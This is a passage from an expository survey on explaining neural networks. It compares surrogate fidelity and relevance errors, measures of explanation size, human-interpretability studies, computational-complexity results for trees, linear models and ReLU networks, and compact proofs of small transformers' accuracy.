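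Ideally, other inputs with the same weighted sum would get nearly the same output. Koriche and colleagues call the average squared difference in output among these inputs, divided by 4, the relevance error. For a classifier with outputs 1 and −1, this is the share of those inputs given a different class. Minimising it for a ReLU network requires searching over sets of features and, for each set, counting over exponentially many inputs. They prove that this is hard for NP^PP, a class believed to contain far harder problems than NP.

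They therefore minimise the fidelity error, the mean squared gap divided by 4, over inputs sampled around x. Each condition that differs from x makes an input less likely by a factor of e^(−σ), so a larger σ keeps the samples closer to x. They prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ · fidelity error.

The surrogate outputs f(x) for every input with the same weighted sum as x, so its gap from the network on these inputs is the difference between f(x) and the network's output. The relevance error is therefore the fidelity error within this group, which is at most the overall fidelity error divided by the group's probability. The group includes every input that matches x on the k chosen conditions, and these inputs have a total probability of at least (1 + e^(−σ))⁻ᵏ. With five conditions, the relevance error is at most 4.8 times the overall fidelity error for σ = 1 and 1.3 times for σ =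 3.

The corners of the example network show that the converse doesn't hold. Here the inputs and classes are coded as 1 and −1, all four corners are equally likely, and three weights are allowed, including one for a constant. At (1, 0), the best surrogate is (1 + x1 − x2)/3, with x1 and x2 in the new coding. Its fidelity error is 1/3, but no other corner has the same weighted sum, so its relevance error is 0. Without the requirement to match the prediction at (1, 0), the best surrogate would have no weights.

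A MIP with a quadratic objective fits the surrogate. Each condition has a weight w and a binary variable u, with the constraints −u ≤ w ≤ u, and the sum of the u variables is at most k. The program uses the network's outputs for the sampled inputs but does not encode the network itself, so the method works with any kind of model. The solver's proof of optimality covers only the sample. A separate statistical bound extends the result to the whole distribution, but for five conditions out of 100 it requires about 2.9 million samples to get within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Koriche and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice.

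In experiments by Koriche and colleagues, the MIP proved its solutions optimal within seconds on small and medium datasets, but not on the largest. A faster approximate algorithm usually came within a few hundredths of the MIP's relevance error. Both had consistently lower relevance errors than LIME. LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error, which the researchers attribute to the fact that LIME does not have to predict correctly at the input it is explaining.

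## Measures of complexity: size, proof length and computing cost

A surrogate limited to k conditions is simple in that a reader has little to take in. Researchers also use "complexity" to mean the size of the model, such as its number of neurons or layers, or the computation needed to obtain an explanation.

A network can score low on one of these three measures and high on another. A network that computes whether an odd number of its n yes-or-no inputs equal 1 needs only n hidden neurons (the example network is the case n = 2), but flipping any input changes the class, so every sufficient set contains all n inputs. A network with millions of neurons that gives every applicant the same answer has an empty sufficient set, which is the shortest possible explanation, but a solver could still take days to prove that the empty set is sufficient.

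### Size, fidelity and coverage

Even the size of an explanation has no single unit. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists depth or the number of nodes or leaves for trees, the number of rules or conditions for rule sets, and the number of relevant features for importance scores. These counts don't convert into one another. For example, the four-leaf tree from the surrogate comparison has three tests, and a linear surrogate for the same network has two weights and a constant, but these counts don't settle which is simpler.

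For surrogates, size trades off against fidelity and coverage, the region where the surrogate is supposed to hold. In the example network, the surrogate "always positive" is correct on 75% of the square. A surrogate that is correct on the whole square requires two inequalities, 0.5 ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5. But "always positive" is correct throughout the smaller region where each input is within 0.25 of the centre.

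Poyiadzi and colleagues show the same trade-off on small artificial datasets. They sampled points from circles of different radii around one input and fitted a logistic surrogate to a network's predictions in each circle. Fidelity generally fell as the circle grew, and one coefficient changed from negative to positive, so different radii could lead to opposite conclusions about that feature. When they fitted trees with no size limit, smaller circles gave smaller trees. They recommend examining a range of radii instead of one, and they warn that a surrogate for a very small region may be of little use even if it is accurate and simple.

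Exact methods fix fidelity at 100% over a stated set of inputs and then minimise the explanation's size. The only ways to shorten an explanation further are to shrink the set of inputs or weaken the guarantee. Size also depends on coverage, since the feature sets grow when features can vary more widely, as happened on the Heart Disease data. Refaeli and colleagues note that most exact methods don't look for the smallest feature set, but stop at one from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee.

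Exact sets can therefore be long, as with the sets of about 500 pixels for handwritten digits. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) warns that exact sets may be too large for human decision makers to take in, and that computing the smallest ones is not a realistic remedy.

### Evidence from readers

Researchers look for small explanations because they assume people understand them better. In experiments, people read shorter explanations faster, but it is much less clear that they make better decisions with them.

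For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed a set of practice questions. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited an alien, a subject nobody knew anything about beforehand. They then predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether changing one fact would alter the answer.

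Lengthening the rules added around 10 seconds to the response time, and introducing new concepts added around 20. Giving a concept its own name and line slowed readers more than spelling it out inside the rules, even though naming it makes the rules shorter. None of these variations significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed. In an earlier experiment, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), new concepts and extra lines also slowed readers much more than repeated terms did.

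People made more mistakes on questions where they had to work out whether a changed input would alter the answer than on other types of question. This is some reason to give people a counterfactual directly instead of expecting them to derive it from a rule.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether simple models lead to better decisions. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Its predictions were the same in every case.

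People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than the other groups did. In the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct the model's large errors on unusual apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference almost disappeared in the last experiment when a note pointed out what was unusual, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment. The coefficients described the model completely, so low fidelity doesn't explain these results.

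Other studies look at the limits of what people can use. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) sets the limit at 32 concepts per explanation, while some existing methods use 1,197. *STL* (2023) examines the common claim that formal logic is easy for people to interpret. It found few experiments, all with people who had some training in formal methods. Short courses helped people read logical specifications but not interpret them correctly.

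There is even less evidence about guarantees. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) cite studies in which sufficient or contrastive sets helped people predict a model's behaviour better than importance scores did. One of these studies introduced Anchors, the sampling method whose sets were usually not sufficient. Participants in that study probably benefited from the form of the explanations, since these came with no proof. There seem to be no experiments that compare a proven explanation with an unproven one of the same length, so nobody knows whether a guarantee helps readers or only makes them more confident.

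### The cost of an answer

Barceló and colleagues avoid human judgement altogether. They call one type of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering the question belongs to a lower class of computational difficulty. They consider three questions and illustrate them with a journal that uses a machine to reject papers:

- What is the smallest change that would alter the decision? (Add a better motivation and delete two formulas.)
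- What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision? (The paper has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points.)
- With some features fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a positive decision? (The journal accepts 1 in 20 papers that don't cite it.)

The table gives their results for yes-or-no inputs, along with the simpler task of checking whether a given set is sufficient.

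| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a given set | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count positive inputs | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. For example, a counterexample can prove that a set is not sufficient. #P contains problems of counting solutions, which most researchers believe are harder than those in Σ₂ᵖ.

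Finding the smallest sufficient set illustrates why networks are the hardest case. In linear models and additive models without interactions, ranking the features by how far each can lower the score is enough to find this set.

In a decision tree, features depend on one another, so no such ranking works. Checking a set is still easy, because one pass through the leaves shows whether any leaf compatible with the fixed features has a different class. The problem is hard because there are so many sets to choose from.

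In a ReLU network, even checking whether a set is sufficient is hard, because a network can compute any logical formula. For inputs of 0 or 1, "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1), which is the second neuron of the example network. "a or b" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), and "not a" is 1 − a. The check can therefore require deciding whether a long formula is true for every assignment of its variables, and no known method is fast on all formulas. Finding the smallest sufficient set involves this hard check as well as a huge number of candidate sets, as with the tree.

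Counting problems for linear models and networks fall in the same complexity class, but Barceló and colleagues show that the count can be efficiently approximated to within a small percentage of its true value for linear models, and probably not for networks. Sampling doesn't solve this problem, because it can't distinguish a share of zero from a share of one in a trillion.

The classes in the table don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness proofs need only a few layers. Using a finer classification, Barceló and colleagues prove that the smallest change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The result applies only when the number of digits in each weight is limited, and it depends on an unproven assumption about the finer classes.

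### Cheap to explain and easy to understand

The measure used by Barceló and colleagues matches the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks, though they don't claim it is the right definition of interpretability. Even for a linear model, an explanation can be quick to compute but hard for a person to understand. Suppose a linear model gives a positive answer when at least 500 of its 1,000 yes-or-no inputs equal 1. If all 1,000 equal 1, a computer can instantly find a smallest sufficient set, but that set contains 500 features.

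The ranking of models also depends on the question. Linear models do better than trees on sufficient sets but worse on counting. The ranking changes again when the question concerns the whole model instead of one prediction. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define a global sufficient set as one that is sufficient at every input. The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest such set.

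| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Linear models | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| ReLU networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

The global problem is easier for trees and networks because, as Bassan and colleagues prove, a model has only one global sufficient set from which nothing can be removed, whereas a single input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets. The global set consists of every feature that affects the class at some input. The deletion algorithm finds it with one test per feature, regardless of the order in which features are tested. For a network, each test could be a MIP with two copies of the network whose inputs agree on the fixed features and whose classes must differ.

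Linear models become harder because a feature with a non-zero weight may never affect the class. With inputs of 0 or 1, the score 4a + 4b + 4c + d − 6 is positive exactly when at least two of a, b and c equal 1, whatever d is. To find out whether a feature with a small weight, like d, ever matters, we have to check whether some combination of the other weights adds up to just below the threshold. With many different weights, this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

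By this measure, a linear model and a deep network are equally hard to interpret globally, though people probably don't understand them equally well. The global set is also not very informative, since it includes every feature that ever matters. In the example network, that means both inputs.

A similar reversal occurs when the guarantee only has to hold with a certain probability. At (1, 0) in the example network, with inputs spread evenly over the square, the class is positive with probability 75% if no feature is fixed. Fixing either feature alone lowers this to 50%, and fixing both raises it to 100%. If the required probability is 70%, the deletion algorithm keeps both features because freeing either one would lower the probability to 50%, even though the empty set meets the requirement.

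Averaging over all inputs removes the problem. The chance that two random inputs have the same class is 62.5%. It rises to 66.7% if they share the value of x1 and to 100% if they share both values. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when another feature is fixed, so the deletion algorithm works again. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, the algorithm runs in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, while the version for one input stays NP-hard. But the condition can then be trivial to meet. If no two records have the same income, fixing income leaves only one matching record, so income alone meets the condition with a probability of 100%.

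*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, in which several models vote on each prediction, and shows that combining just two linear models is enough to make explanations hard to compute. The example network suggests why, because its positive class is the band where two linear rules overlap, x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5. With many yes-or-no inputs and a narrower band, deciding whether any combination of inputs falls inside is again the subset-sum problem.

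Explanations are easier to compute for a small number of decision trees. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, which a computer can check one by one, but a hundred trees with two leaves each can have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Reducing the computation therefore means using fewer trees, because making each tree smaller is not enough.

The computing time needed to explain an additive model depends on how its inputs are recorded. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) show that if each feature can take only a few fixed values, finding a smallest sufficient set of features takes polynomial time, because a computer can try every value in every component. If the features are continuous, the problem is coNP-hard when the components are neural networks, but still takes polynomial time when they are smooth curves made of cubic pieces. Replacing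 exact age with ten age bands can therefore make a model much faster to explain, though a person looking at its curves would hardly notice the difference. Refaeli and colleagues proved that allowing interactions between features, even of some fixed order, makes the problem as hard as it is for unrestricted networks.

These are all worst-case results for whole classes of models, so they reveal little about a particular network. Tjeng and colleagues found that a small network can take much longer to verify than a large one. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that for many kinds of explanation, even the worst-case complexity is unknown.

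### Proof length

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure understanding by how much it shortens a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no ReLU neurons, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

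Gross and colleagues studied the weights to work out how the transformers do this. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is smaller by one. The transformer then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest one dominates the output.

They turned this account into proofs of a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy. Each proof has an argument that holds for any weights and a calculation of the bound from one transformer's weights. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. A good proof is short and gives a bound close to the true accuracy.

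| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, no averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column shows how many numbers are still needed to describe the transformer's behaviour, given the proof's assumptions about its structure. Brute force uses no such assumptions, so it needs 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers.

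The cubic proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the transformer is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. For the input (10, 20, 60, 5), it is enough to check sequences made of 60, 5 and either 10 or 20. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of the fourth power.

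The sub-cubic proofs also use the steep fall in attention. They treat all numbers well below the largest as one case and assume the worst copying error among them. This makes the proof about one-sixteenth as long as the cubic one, but lowers the proven accuracy to 70.2%.

Much of the loss comes from bounding parts of the calculation separately, which lets a number they share take a different value in each part. Interval arithmetic has the same weakness. The averaging step reduces this loss by moving the shared number's average effect from one part to the other before bounding them. This doubles the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

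Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for transformers that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to test both how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

The main obstacle is noise. Gross and colleagues can replace the attention calculation as a whole with a very simple pattern and introduce only small errors. But the calculation multiplies four matrices, and if they simplify each matrix separately, the proof must assume the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude too large, so the proof shows almost nothing about accuracy. The errors don't actually combine this way, but there may be no short explanation why. Gross and colleagues also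 found no way to shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they say the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insight into the transformers.

These proofs use no MIP, but a solver's branching tree is also a proof, and its length is easy to count. For the example network with both inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, the tree from the loose bounds has three linear programs. A person can give a shorter proof. The score depends only on x1 + x2, and it rises until this sum reaches 1, then falls. The sum lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so the score is lowest at one of these ends, and it is 0.1 at both. This proof is short because it uses a fact about how the network works, and it also explains the answer. Few people would call a tree with thousands of branches an explanation, although it is an equally valid proof.

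However, a proof can become shorter without anyone understanding the network better. Tjeng and colleagues made their search trees for the same network hundreds of times smaller by tightening the bounds on its neurons, but they learned nothing new about how it recognises digits. The count used by Gross and colleagues also leaves out the work of finding the proof, which in their case included reverse engineering the transformer by hand.
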